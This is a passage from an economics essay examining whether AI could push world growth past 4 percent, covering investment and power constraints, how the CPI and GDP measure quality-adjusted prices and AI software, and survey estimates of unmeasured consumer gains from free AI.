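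The World Bank sees promise in "small AI", which can run on phones with a weak connection. It could help farmers identify crop diseases or give students lessons in their own language. These uses could greatly improve lives in the poorest countries, but world economic growth depends mainly on large middle-income countries such as China and India.

Growth in private investment in emerging and developing economies slowed from 10.8 percent a year in the 2000s to 7 percent in the 2010s and 2.7 percent in the first half of the 2020s. China explains part of the decline, but the slowdown is widespread.

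Past investment booms show how much a recovery could add. The World Bank studied periods when a country's private investment grew unusually fast for several years, typically by 11 percent a year. Output growth was about 2 percentage points higher than in other years, and annual TFP growth rose from 0.5 to 1.6 percent. If economies that make up half of the emerging group's output had such a boom at the same time, the group's growth would rise from 4.4 to about 5.4 percent, the rate it needs to bring world growth to 4 percent on its own.

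These booms often followed reforms to institutions, trade and public finances, so the investment did not cause all of the extra growth. AI could help by making projects more profitable, but it can't stabilise a currency or make courts enforce contracts. Rising private investment and more reliable electricity would therefore be better evidence of a lasting change than growth in chatbot users.

### Which constraints AI can relax

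The constraints below run from the easiest for AI itself to relax to the hardest. The order is a judgement, and the middle places are especially uncertain.

| Constraint | How AI could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising firms | Connect old systems, train staff, run new companies | Managers' decisions and resistance |
| Physical work | Control robots and guide human workers | Making reliable robots in large numbers |
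| Electricity and chips | Design better chips, use existing grids more fully | Factories, power lines and permits |
| Investment | Raise profits and cut construction costs | Saving, and lenders' willingness to take risks |
| Spread to poorer countries | Provide expert advice cheaply | Electricity, internet access and institutions |
| Law and public consent | Prepare applications, show that systems are safe | People's willingness to agree |

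Optimists expect high rewards to ease most of these bottlenecks. Electricity, for example, is a small share of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts construction at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $5 billion a year if spread over six years. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at full power uses only about $0.5 billion of electricity a year. Doubling that price would raise the total annual cost by less than a tenth, so the owner could pay far more than usual to get power sooner.

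Suppliers have begun to respond to such customers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the three largest turbine makers are expanding production and that an Italian competitor has returned to the American market. Ontiveros and colleagues add that engine and fuel-cell makers have already made the turbine shortage far easier to overcome than many feared.

But suppliers also remember earlier booms. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, equipment makers are expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones because they don't want to be left with too much capacity. A turbine factory takes decades to pay off, and nobody knows what AI companies will order in 2032, so a manufacturer may not build one even if prices are high this year.

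Offering more money does even less to secure land, permits and trust. A developer can move up the queue for a turbine by offering twice as much, but can't legally pay a grid operator to skip a safety study. A town that has voted against a data centre may be suspicious of a larger offer. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Fortune that utilities also "got out of practice" at building after about 25 years of little growth in demand.

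The two sides are partly describing different constraints. Where companies can buy what they need, high profits should increase supply within a few years, so a five-year wait for a turbine would delay growth of 4 percent without ruling it out. But a shortage can last as long as people withhold permission. Developers can often move a data centre to a more willing town or country, but a hospital or school has to follow the rules of the place where its patients or pupils live.

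## How the consumer price index handles better and new products

Even if all these constraints loosened, official growth would pass 4 percent only if statisticians recorded the extra output. That depends on how well they measure prices, and prices are hard to measure when products keep changing. If an AI subscription costs the same as last year and is twice as useful, its price has in effect halved, but a price index may show no change.

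The American consumer price index (CPI) tracks what households pay for a basket of goods and services. Its methods are unusually well documented, and much of the measurement of American GDP depends on them.

### Basket, weights and prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the CPI. It surveys households about what they buy and where, and uses the answers to weight each item by its share of spending. The change in the index is roughly the sum of each item's price change multiplied by its weight. A 10 percent price rise for an item with a 2 percent share of spending therefore raises the index by about 0.2 percent.

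BLS collects about 100,000 prices from some 21,500 shops and other businesses in 75 urban areas, and surveys rents separately. It turns these into indexes for 243 kinds of item in each of 32 areas, then averages them.

The weights are always somewhat out of date. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) explains that the weights for 2024 came from spending in 2022. A product whose share of spending triples in two years therefore has only about a third of the weight it should have. The sample of products also takes four years to rotate fully. New kinds of familiar products, such as electric bicycles, enter as it rotates, but products that fit no existing category, such as smartwatches when they first appeared, are harder to add.

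### Replacing and adjusting products

BLS tries to price exactly the same products every month, but shops stop selling them. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) cites an estimate from 1995 data that about 4 percent of prices in an average month involved a replacement, or about 30 percent over a year. BLS then has to decide how much of the price difference between the old and new products reflects a difference in quality. It uses four main methods:

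- If the two products are nearly identical, it compares their prices directly.
- If it can't compare them, it usually assumes that the price changed as much as the prices of similar items. Any remaining difference counts as quality.
- For cars and computers, it estimates what the new features cost to produce and adds a markup. If a new car costs $1,000 more than the old model and its extra features are worth $400, only $600 counts as a price rise.
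- For televisions, phones, internet access and most clothing, it uses a hedonic regression, which estimates the value of each feature from the prices of many different versions.

BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives a simplified example for shirts:

> ln(price) = constant + 0.15 × long sleeves + 0.25 × pure cotton

Each feature counts as 1 if the shirt has it and 0 if not. Suppose a $30 long-sleeved shirt in pure cotton replaces a $20 short-sleeved shirt in a cotton blend. The regression implies that the old shirt would have cost $20 × e^0.40, or $29.84, with the new features. BLS therefore records a price rise of 16 cents instead of $10. In another example, a $1,250 plasma television replaces a $250 tube set. After adjustment, the price has fallen by 7 percent instead of rising by 400 percent.

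Matsumoto and Stockburger cite a study estimating that these adjustments, excluding those for housing, together lower official inflation by only 0.04 percentage points a year, though people often assume the effect is large. Most items get no explicit adjustment, and the adjustments BLS makes can raise measured inflation as well as lower it. For example, a new model may cost $100 more but offer only $60 worth of improvements.

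BLS lists the adjustment method for some items, including computer software, as "none". This mattered less when companies sold software in numbered versions. In the Federal Reserve research note *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain that shops discounted the old version when a better one came out. BLS was still tracking the old version, so it recorded the discount, which roughly reflected the value of the improvement.

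With a subscription, every customer gets the new version at once and nobody sells the old one at a discount. A hedonic regression would not easily solve the problem either, because it needs many versions on sale at different prices, with features that can be listed. A few AI companies charging similar monthly fees don't provide much to compare.

### From the CPI to GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, divides household spending on each category by a price index called a deflator, usually the matching CPI item index. If spending on a category rises by 10 percent and its price index by 4 percent, BEA records real growth of about 6 percent. If the true price, allowing for better quality, had fallen by 2 percent, real growth would have been about 12 percent.

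The same error can matter far more for GDP than for the CPI. Barbarino and colleagues report that software and accessories made up 0.035 percent of the core CPI, which excludes food and energy, but 1.2 percent of the equivalent index for consumption in GDP, where the same price index therefore had 34 times as much weight. BLS asks households what they spend on software, while BEA starts from what companies say they sell to consumers. Households may forget small purchases, and companies may include software that people buy for work.

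AI's effect on GDP depends on who buys it. GDP counts only final output, so AI that a company uses up in making something else largely cancels out. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for AI and sells $1,000 of advice to households. Ignoring other costs, the AI company contributes $100 to GDP and the law firm $900. If the AI does twice as much for the same $100 the next year, but the firm sells the same advice at the same price, the two companies still contribute $1,000 in total.

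| | AI company's real output | Law firm's real output minus AI used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians notice the improvement | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Statisticians miss it | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |

The total is right in both cases, because households are no better off. They gain only when the firm provides more, cheaper or better advice. Statisticians can count extra advice and record a lower price, but better advice at the old price is another quality change, and BLS does not adjust for quality in legal services.

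Even the basic price data for legal services are poor. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that BLS last published its CPI for legal services in September 2024, and that the unpublished figures since then have shown "erratic changes". BEA therefore decided to use producer prices. Improvements in the AI that companies buy can thus go uncounted in GDP because of errors in the prices of what those companies sell.

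AI that households buy is final output, so an error in its price directly distorts GDP. The same is true of AI that counts as investment, such as chips or software that a company uses for more than a year. The 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) also treats model training as investment, extending the existing practice of counting research and development that way.

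AI exports add to the exporting country's GDP even if a foreign company uses them as a running cost. For the world as a whole they cancel out, as in the law firm example.

### A subscription that becomes twice as useful

Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month and makes up 0.1 percent of consumer spending, as it would if one household in three subscribed and the average household spent about $80,000 a year. Over the next year the price stays the same but the service becomes twice as useful, meaning customers would value it as much as two of the old subscriptions.

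A constant amount of usefulness now costs half as much, so the true price has fallen by 50 percent. BLS records no change. The error in the index is:

> overstated inflation = weight × missed price fall = 0.1% × 50% = 0.05 percentage points

The error grows in proportion to the weight. The last column of the table shows the error multiplied by two-thirds, the approximate share of consumer spending in American GDP.

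| Share of consumer spending | Inflation overstated by | GDP growth understated by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.03 points |
| 0.5% | 0.25 points | 0.17 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.33 points |
| 2% | 1.0 points | 0.67 points |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |

At today's likely weights, the error is too small to matter for the four percent threshold. It could hide 0.7 points of growth, the smallest gap between forecast world growth and 4 percent, only if households spent about 2 percent of their budgets on AI. By comparison, BLS gave internet services a weight of 0.93 percent at the end of 2024. The AI would also have to become twice as useful every year, because a single doubling distorts growth only in the year it happens.

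A new service that enters the index late causes a different error. Suppose it launches at $40 a month and gets 20 percent cheaper each year, and BLS adds it after three years, when it costs about $20. At a weight of 0.1 percent, the missed price decline would have lowered the index by 0.02 percentage points a year. BLS tracks the price after adding the service but does not revise the earlier figures. If the company had instead launched at a low introductory price and raised it before BLS added the service, the index would have missed a price rise and understated inflation.

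BLS would miss the largest gain even if it added the service on its first day. The service had no price before its launch, so BLS has nothing to compare the first price with. Economists can estimate the lowest price at which nobody would buy the service and treat the launch as a fall from that price, but official indexes don't do this.

Mobile phones are the best-known case. They went on sale in the United States in 1983, but BLS did not add them to the CPI until 1998. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that leaving them out made the telecommunications price index rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast. If telecommunications were 2 percent of spending, this error would add about 0.05 points a year to measured overall inflation, as much as in the subscription example.

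### Evidence that official figures overstate inflation

Lighting is an extreme example of how price indexes can miss improvements in quality. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself instead of the price of candles, lamps or bulbs. He burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp to measure the light it gave off. He found that conventional price indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by about 3.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1992, or by a factor of roughly 900 over the whole period.

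This works because light from a candle and light from a fluorescent tube can be measured in the same physical unit. Most products have no such unit, and few have improved as much as lighting, so the figure can't be applied to the whole economy.

In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee, estimated that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. It went through the index category by category, using existing studies where it could and its own judgement elsewhere. Better and new products accounted for 0.6 points of the overstatement, shoppers moving to cheaper stores for 0.1, and shoppers switching to goods that had become relatively cheaper for 0.4.

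BLS has since fixed part of the problem. In 1999 it adopted a formula for most items that accounts for people switching between similar products, which lowered measured inflation by 0.2 or 0.3 points a year. Later estimates of the total error are therefore somewhat smaller. Matsumoto and Stockburger report that four former members of the commission estimated it at 0.7 to 0.9 points in 2000, and that David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd estimated it at 0.87 in 2003, including 0.37 from quality and new goods. Brent Moulton, a former BEA official, estimated 0.85 in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018).

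These estimates are less independent than they look because they build on one another and on many of the same product studies. They all rely on judgement where no studies exist.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues used a different method in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When one company's product drives another's off the market, statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price change from the old product to the new one was the same as for surviving products. But the new product probably replaced the old one because it was better or cheaper, so this assumption overstates inflation.

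They estimated the error from the market share of surviving producers. If customers keep moving from survivors to newcomers, the newcomers must offer better value. With s as the elasticity of substitution between products:

> missed growth = fall in survivors' market share, in percent/(s − 1)

If s is 4 and survivors lose 1.5 percent of their market share in a year, statisticians miss about 0.5 percentage points of growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues found a similar error for American business between 1983 and 2013. They also found that the error did not grow much after 2005, so it can't explain why productivity growth slowed.

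### Evidence that they understate it

A more recent study by the economists David Argente, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Munseob Lee reaches the opposite conclusion. They also infer prices from what people buy, but they do so for consumer spending as a whole. BFI's *Inferring Prices from Quantities* (2026), a brief from a research institute at the University of Chicago, describes their work.

Their example is Greek yogurt, which improved between 2007 and 2017 while its price stayed about the same. No price index would show the improvement, but regular yogurt lost almost 50 percentage points of market share. Statisticians who know the price of regular yogurt can work backwards from that loss:

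> change in overall price = change in price of regular yogurt + change in its market share/(s − 1)

The changes here are in logarithms. If the price of regular yogurt stays the same, its share halves and s is 4, the overall price of yogurt falls by about 21 percent. This calculation doesn't require measuring the protein or the texture.

Argente, Hsieh and Lee then chose a set of products whose official prices they considered reliable and used its share of spending to infer the price of everything else. They compared the result with an index built from about 200 categories of official data to approximate BEA's own. The approximate index understated inflation by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year on average between 1959 and 2019.

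| Estimate | Period or date | Error in measured inflation, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Boskin Commission | 1996 | +1.1 |
| Former commission members | 2000 | +0.7 to +0.9 |
| Lebow and Rudd | 2003 | +0.87 |
| Moulton | 2018 | +0.85 |
| Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, replaced products only | 1983–2013 | about +0.5 |
| Argente, Hsieh and Lee | 1959–2019 | −0.3 to −1.0 |

The studies disagree partly because they correct different errors. Argente, Hsieh and Lee accept that statisticians miss improvements in quality and variety, but argue that statisticians also put new products in the wrong categories. An iPad, for example, could count as a computer, a television or a phone. These mistakes give the categories the wrong weights, which can bias the index downward.

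Suppose computers are 2 percent of spending and get 15 percent cheaper each year. If statisticians add new products worth another 2 percent of spending to that category and treat their prices as falling just as fast, although those prices are stable, measured inflation will be 0.3 percentage points too low. Looking only for missed quality improvements won't reveal this error, and correcting only for them could make the index less accurate.

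The studies also cover different indexes. Boskin's 1.1 points are for the 1990s CPI, while BEA's index already allows for much of the switching between goods. But this switching accounts for at most 0.4 points, far less than the whole difference between the studies.

The new result also has weaknesses. If Boskin's 0.6 points for quality and new goods is roughly right, wrong weights would have to lower measured inflation by a very large 0.9 to 1.6 points a year to produce the total. The method also treats every unexplained shift in spending as a sign of a price change. But people may have bought Greek yogurt because it was fashionable, and they spend more on health care and travel as they get richer, whatever happens to prices.

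When the elasticity s is above 1, a product that loses market share must be facing better or cheaper competition. When s is below 1, the same loss means that its competitors have become more expensive. It is safe to assume that s is above 1 for two kinds of yogurt, but much less safe for housing, medicine and computers.

The older estimates give good reason to think that statisticians miss many improvements in individual products. But they don't establish that measured inflation is too high overall, because none of them included a test for the errors in weights that Argente, Hsieh and Lee describe. Until other researchers check the new method, even the direction of the total error is uncertain.

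Measurement error matters less than it might seem to whether AI lifts growth above 4 percent. If official figures understate growth by half a point both before and after AI, the increase they show is still right. AI would distort the comparison only if it changed the size of the error.

### AI and software in the 2026 statistics

Software prices in early 2026 showed how such a change could happen. The price index for software and accessories had fallen by about 5 percent a year for decades. Barbarino and colleagues report that it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, adding two-thirds of a percentage point to annualised core consumer inflation.

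They suspect that much of this was measurement error. The CPI category includes flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70 percent as data centres bought up memory chips. BEA used the same index for its own category, which contains no flash drives. Software companies may also have raised subscription prices because customers were using more AI, in which case part of the increase reflected a larger quantity rather than a higher price.

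Better software could account for some of the rest. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models from three companies on a range of tests and found an average improvement of 39 percent over the period. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to consumer software, its annualised price rise would fall from 74 percent to 31 percent. If half did, the rise would almost disappear. Nobody knows what fraction carries over, and gains on mathematics and programming tests are a poor guide to the value of a video game or a tax program.

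One of their corrections seems too large. They estimate that removing flash drives and blank discs would cut the category's contribution to inflation by about a quarter. Software would then be the whole category, but by their own figures software prices rose as fast as the category did, so removing the drives and discs should have changed almost nothing. The case for a large error depends mainly on quality and subscription pricing.

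If the whole contribution was an error, the error took about 0.4 points off annualised GDP growth during those four months. Over a full year, the category added only 0.1 points to core inflation, so the effect on annual growth was well under a tenth of a point. But prices kept rising, and *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that the CPI for software was a record 17 percent higher in June than a year earlier.

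BEA announced in June that it would stop relying on the CPI alone for software. Starting with its 30 September update, it would use a new index that combines the CPI with producer prices for video games and for web hosting and similar services. The new index better matches the products in BEA's category, but BEA did not mention any adjustment for AI features in the announcement. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) calls this and two other changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds", but notes that the timing is awkward after political attacks on the statistical agencies.

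Korinek and McKelvey show how much a full quality adjustment could change the figures. They tracked the cheapest AI model at each level of ability and found that the price per word fragment fell by about 97 percent a year. They lowered this estimate to 94 percent to account for the longer answers that models now write. Statisticians rarely see quality-adjusted prices fall by even 20 to 30 percent a year.

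With similar adjustments for training, they estimate that American AI output grew more than 20-fold in 2025, while spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion to $219 billion, or from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent of GDP. Most of this output was a running cost for other companies, so it largely cancels out of GDP. If all of it had been final output, it would have added about 1.5 percentage points to American growth that year, calculated by multiplying its average share of GDP by its logarithmic growth.

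Such a large adjustment would also be hard to defend for the AI that households buy. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) points out that, beyond a certain point, extra speed and power may be worth little to users. Someone who uses AI to write birthday invitations gains almost nothing when it learns to prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey also caution that the link between test results and economic value is uncertain.

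Other countries are only beginning to decide whether to include AI services. South Korea proposed in July to add cloud storage and software subscriptions to its basket, according to MLex's *Cloud, software services to replace peanuts in proposed South Korea CPI basket* (2026). The head of Ukraine's statistics service does not expect to include a ChatGPT subscription in the next update, according to *Ukraine's Statistics Service to update consumer set, may include online subscriptions*. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) added 27 items to its basket this year and highlighted some of them, including houmous and dashboard cameras, but none of those it highlighted was an AI service.

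Changes in method alone could move measured world growth across the 4 percent line, as they did in Guthmann's hypothetical economy. If many countries began to adjust AI prices in the same few years, world growth would appear to speed up even if the economy had not changed. Agencies do not always apply new methods to old data. BLS leaves past CPI figures as they are, and BEA's 2026 update reaches back only to 2021. A fair test of whether growth has passed 4 percent therefore needs figures that use the same methods throughout the period.

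## Consumer gains from AI that GDP and price indexes miss

A better price index would capture more of the value of the AI that people buy. But a great deal of AI use is free and produces nothing for sale, such as when someone asks a chatbot to draft a contract, practises Spanish with it or gets it to explain a blood test. GDP excludes most unpaid work by design, so leaving out these gains is not a measurement error. They don't count towards the four percent threshold, which refers to GDP, but they could in principle improve people's lives as much as faster growth would.

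### When free AI replaces a paid service

Suppose a woman renovating her kitchen needs a contract with her builder. The contract is worth $700 to her and a lawyer charges $500, so hiring the lawyer leaves her with a consumer surplus of $200. With a free chatbot, she could write an equally good contract in two hours. If she values that time at $50, her surplus rises to $650.

| | Lawyer writes it | AI helps, lawyer has no other work | AI helps, lawyer finds other work |
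|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to GDP | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Client's gain | $200 | $650 | $650 |
| Lawyer's income | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Client's gain plus lawyer's income | $700 | $650 | $1,150 |

If the lawyer has nothing else to do, GDP falls by $500. The client is $450 better off, but the lawyer has lost more than that. The large overall gain comes only when the lawyer finds other work, and by then GDP has recovered. So when GDP falls and consumer surplus rises, people are not always better off overall.

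In the lecture *GDP-B* (2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls products that have this effect "transition goods". One of his examples is Wikipedia, which replaced printed encyclopedias, and part of the gain to readers was a transfer from publishers.

AI often does work that nobody would have been paid to do. A client who would pay at most $100 for a contract would not have hired the lawyer. With AI, that client gains $50 after subtracting the value of the two hours it takes, and GDP doesn't change. Much of the help people get from AI with languages and medical questions is probably like this, since few of them would have paid for a tutor or another appointment.

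### AI in unpaid work at home

Statistical agencies seldom measure unpaid work. Coyle (2024) notes that the American and British agencies publish figures on household production only occasionally. She argues that digital technology had not yet saved people as much time at home as the washing machine did.

Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to produce consumer gains that GDP and price indexes miss. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is based on browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The researchers scored each household's 2021 browsing by how much ChatGPT could have helped with it. High-scoring households were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, so the researchers used the scores to separate ChatGPT's effect from other reasons why adopters might differ from non-adopters.

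They found that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks stayed the same. Yet people mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks, such as studying, job hunting and research. Using a model of how households divide their time, they inferred that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at these tasks, well above the 25 to 56 percent found in studies of paid work.

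The estimate is fragile, though. A household one standard deviation higher on the score was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. To estimate what adoption changed, the method in effect divides by 0.025, which multiplies any other difference between the households by 40. People who spent 2021 studying or looking for work might have moved towards leisure anyway as their lives changed. The researchers control for age, income, region and the general mix of browsing, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

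The records also exclude phone use and everything people do offline. If time on productive tasks did not fall, some of the extra leisure browsing must have replaced other activities, and not all of those were chores.

### Asking people what they would accept to give something up

Nobody pays for a web search, so economists can't estimate its value from sales. They can ask how much money people would want to give it up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each Facebook user in the study a single random amount between $1 and $1,000 to stop using the site for a month. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook.

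The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Each year's sample had fewer than 1,500 people, so the margins of error were too wide to show whether the value had really fallen.

The same researchers also asked about whole categories of service, this time without real payments, and collected about 65,000 answers. The median person wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 without email, $3,648 without online maps and $168 without music.

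These figures are hard to treat as additions to national income. The medians for all eight categories add up to about $32,000 a year, more than half of American GDP per person at the time. Many people need search and email for their jobs, so part of the value already appears in GDP through their work. Each question also covered the loss of only one service, which hurts less if the others remain, so the sum does not measure the loss of all of them together.

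Brynjolfsson and several colleagues have proposed a measure called GDP-B, with the B standing for "benefits". The simpler of the two methods in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues' *GDP-B* (2019) treats the value of free goods as extra income:

> total income = GDP + amount users would accept to give up free goods

They valued Facebook at $506 a year for each of its 202 million American users in 2017, or about $102 billion in total, and at zero in 2003, before it existed. Including this value adds 0.68 percentage points to growth over the 14 years, or 0.05 points a year. Their other method, which treats Facebook's launch as a fall in price to zero from the level at which nobody would have used it, adds 0.11 points a year.

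Better smartphones add much more, about 0.63 points a year, according to the later abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025). The estimate draws on an experiment at a Dutch university that measured how much people valued their phone cameras, so it is at best a rough guide to gains elsewhere.

### What generative AI is worth to Americans

Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson reported in 2025 that Americans had gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. The slides of Collis, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, show the calculation. About 82.3 million adults used these tools, and on average they wanted $98 to give them up for a month:

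> 82.3 million × $98 × 12 = $97 billion a year

Users gained about $97 billion, while the AI companies' American revenue was about $7 billion, so users received about 93 percent of the combined total. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts the users' gain at about 0.33 percent of American GDP.

Newer estimates include those in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a survey from July 2026.

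| Date | Average value per user, a month | Median value | Users | Total a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | about $3 | 82 million | $97 billion | 0.3% |
| July 2025 | $98 | about $3 | 99 million | $116 billion | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | about $11 | 115 million | $172 billion | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | slightly lower | – | – | $183 billion | 0.6% |

The estimates for 2024 and July 2025 may rest on the same survey. Collis dates the $98 to the end of 2024, while the 2026 paper dates it to July 2025 and mentions a smaller survey from December 2024 in which the median was $0.52. The difference between $97 billion and $116 billion comes entirely from the number of users, so it isn't evidence that AI became more valuable to each user.

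A few users account for much of the total. In March 2026, 12 percent of users refused even $500, the highest offer. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI at the median instead, the total would be about $16 billion. The people who refused $500 may value AI at well above that amount, or they may not have taken the question seriously.

Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and it is unclear whether this made the valuations too high or too low. People often exaggerate when a choice has no consequences, but Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choice had real consequences. The samples came from an online panel whose members may be keener on technology than most people. Almost half of the users also used AI for work, so some of the surplus may already appear in GDP as higher output.

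The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the evidence from home computers. If someone spends three hours a week on online chores and AI doubles their efficiency, they save about 6.5 hours a month. With that saving, the median user, who would give up AI for $11 a month, would value free time at less than $2 an hour, while the average of $124.50 implies a more plausible $19. Either most people save much less time than the browsing study suggests, or they don't realise how much they save.

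### Losses that also go unmeasured

Technology can also make people worse off in ways that price indexes miss. Suppose a company replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot and keeps its prices the same, but customers now need 20 minutes longer to correct a wrong bill. The index would not change, yet someone who has five such problems a year and values an hour at $20 would lose about $33. Across all American adults, that would total about $9 billion a year, or 5 percent of the estimated surplus from AI. The figures in this example are invented, but on this scale bad customer service alone would probably not cancel the gains.

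In *Unmeasured Gains and Losses from Technology*, the economist Dean Baker points out that the CPI tracks the price of internet access but does not account for most people now needing it, often at $80 a month or more. If a bank closes its last local branch and a customer has to get a connection just to bank online, the customer loses $960 a year, and GDP may even rise. An AI subscription could become a similar expense if schools or employers came to expect one. Baker also mentions unmeasured gains, such as telemedicine and less commuting, and argues that a full account has to include both gains and losses.

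Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a service can count this kind of dependence as a benefit. In a laboratory study in the Netherlands, the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, but less than €1 to give up Skype. Participants said that everyone they knew used WhatsApp. If they and their contacts could have moved to another service together, each of them would have lost far less.

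AI could produce the same pattern. A job applicant may want a large payment to stop using AI if every rival uses it, even if all the applicants would be just as well off if none of them used it. Habit can also inflate the figures. Brynjolfsson's lecture cites a study that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control.

### How large the missed gains would have to be

Suppose official world growth is 3.2 percent, the OECD's forecast for 2026, and household consumption makes up 60 percent of GDP. For faster growth to be hiding in consumer prices, statisticians would have to overstate consumer inflation by more than they did before:

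> missed growth = consumption share × extra overstatement of inflation
>
> 0.8 = 0.6 × 1.3

The error would have to grow by about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is more than the 1.1 points the Boskin Commission estimated for the entire error in the American CPI. Starting from the World Bank's forecast of 2.8 percent for 2028, it would have to grow by 2 points.

Only an increase in the error counts. In the example below, statisticians missed half a point of growth a year before AI.

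| | Before AI | With AI, same error | With AI, larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official growth | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Missed growth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Growth including missed gains | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Adding the missed half point only to recent figures would show an acceleration that did not happen. Adding it to all years would raise average world growth in the 2010s from 3.8 percent to 4.3 percent, which is above four percent without any contribution from AI.

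Past gains may have been larger than those from AI so far. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the American surplus from AI rose by $67 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. By the simpler GDP-B method, that would add 0.2 percentage points to the year's growth, about a third of the estimate for smartphones. The comparison is loose because the two estimates come from different methods. But if phones now improve more slowly than they did in the 2010s, total missed growth could be lower today than it was then.

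### The test from the last productivity slowdown

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but 1.3 percent a year over the following decade. Some suggested that the slowdown was largely an illusion, because official figures missed the value of smartphones, social networks and other new products. Syverson (2017) tested this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*.

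Syverson first calculated how much output the slowdown had cost. The published article puts it at $3 trillion a year or more. The figures below come from Syverson's 2016 working paper, which uses $2.7 trillion, or about $8,400 per person. To explain the slowdown, people would have to have gained that much from new technology since 2004, on top of any consumer surplus they already enjoyed. Four kinds of evidence counted against it:

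- Productivity slowed in 29 of 30 countries, and the slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband or where technology industries made up more of the economy.
- The largest estimate of what Americans had gained from the internet since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. Most other estimates were below $150 billion.
- If technology industries had produced the missing output, their real output in 2015 would have been 4.8 times its 2004 level. Official figures show 1.6 times.
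- If companies had paid workers to make products that they then gave away, measured national income would have risen above measured output. It did, but this began in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from high profits, not wages.

Syverson considers none of these decisive alone. The comparison with consumer surplus estimates has since weakened, because newer estimates are much larger. Brynjolfsson's lecture gives a very preliminary figure of $900 a month for 24 categories of digital goods. If that applied to every American adult, it would total almost $2.9 trillion a year, about as much as the missing output. But the figure includes email and search, which people already used in 2004, and it doesn't allow for people switching between categories. The evidence from other countries and the technology industries does not depend on such surveys.

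The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued that official figures had understated American productivity growth for decades, perhaps substantially. This is compatible with Syverson's result, because an error lasting 60 years would mean that living standards rose faster than measured but would not explain a change in productivity growth in 2004.

The same approach gives a rough test for AI in the United States. If GDP statistics missed 0.8 points of growth a year for five years, about 4 percent of GDP, or $1.3 trillion a year, would go uncounted. For AI to account for that gap, its surplus would have to rise from $183 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion. The increase would be about as much as Americans gain from ten of the most popular digital goods combined. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* puts that gain at $1.29 trillion.

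Consumer gains would reach that level in under five years if they kept growing by 58 percent a year, as they did up to July 2026. But more than half of Americans aged 18 to 64 already use AI, so new users can't account for most of the increase. Even if everyone in that age group used AI, the average person would have to value it at about $590 a month, nearly five times the figure for March 2026. The average value fell slightly between March and July.

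## Telling a lasting change in growth from a temporary boom

World growth varies from year to year even when nothing fundamental has changed, so a few good years can look like a lasting change. It would take about a decade to tell the difference from GDP figures alone. Evidence about the causes of growth, such as productivity, can arrive sooner.

### How long a real change takes to stand out

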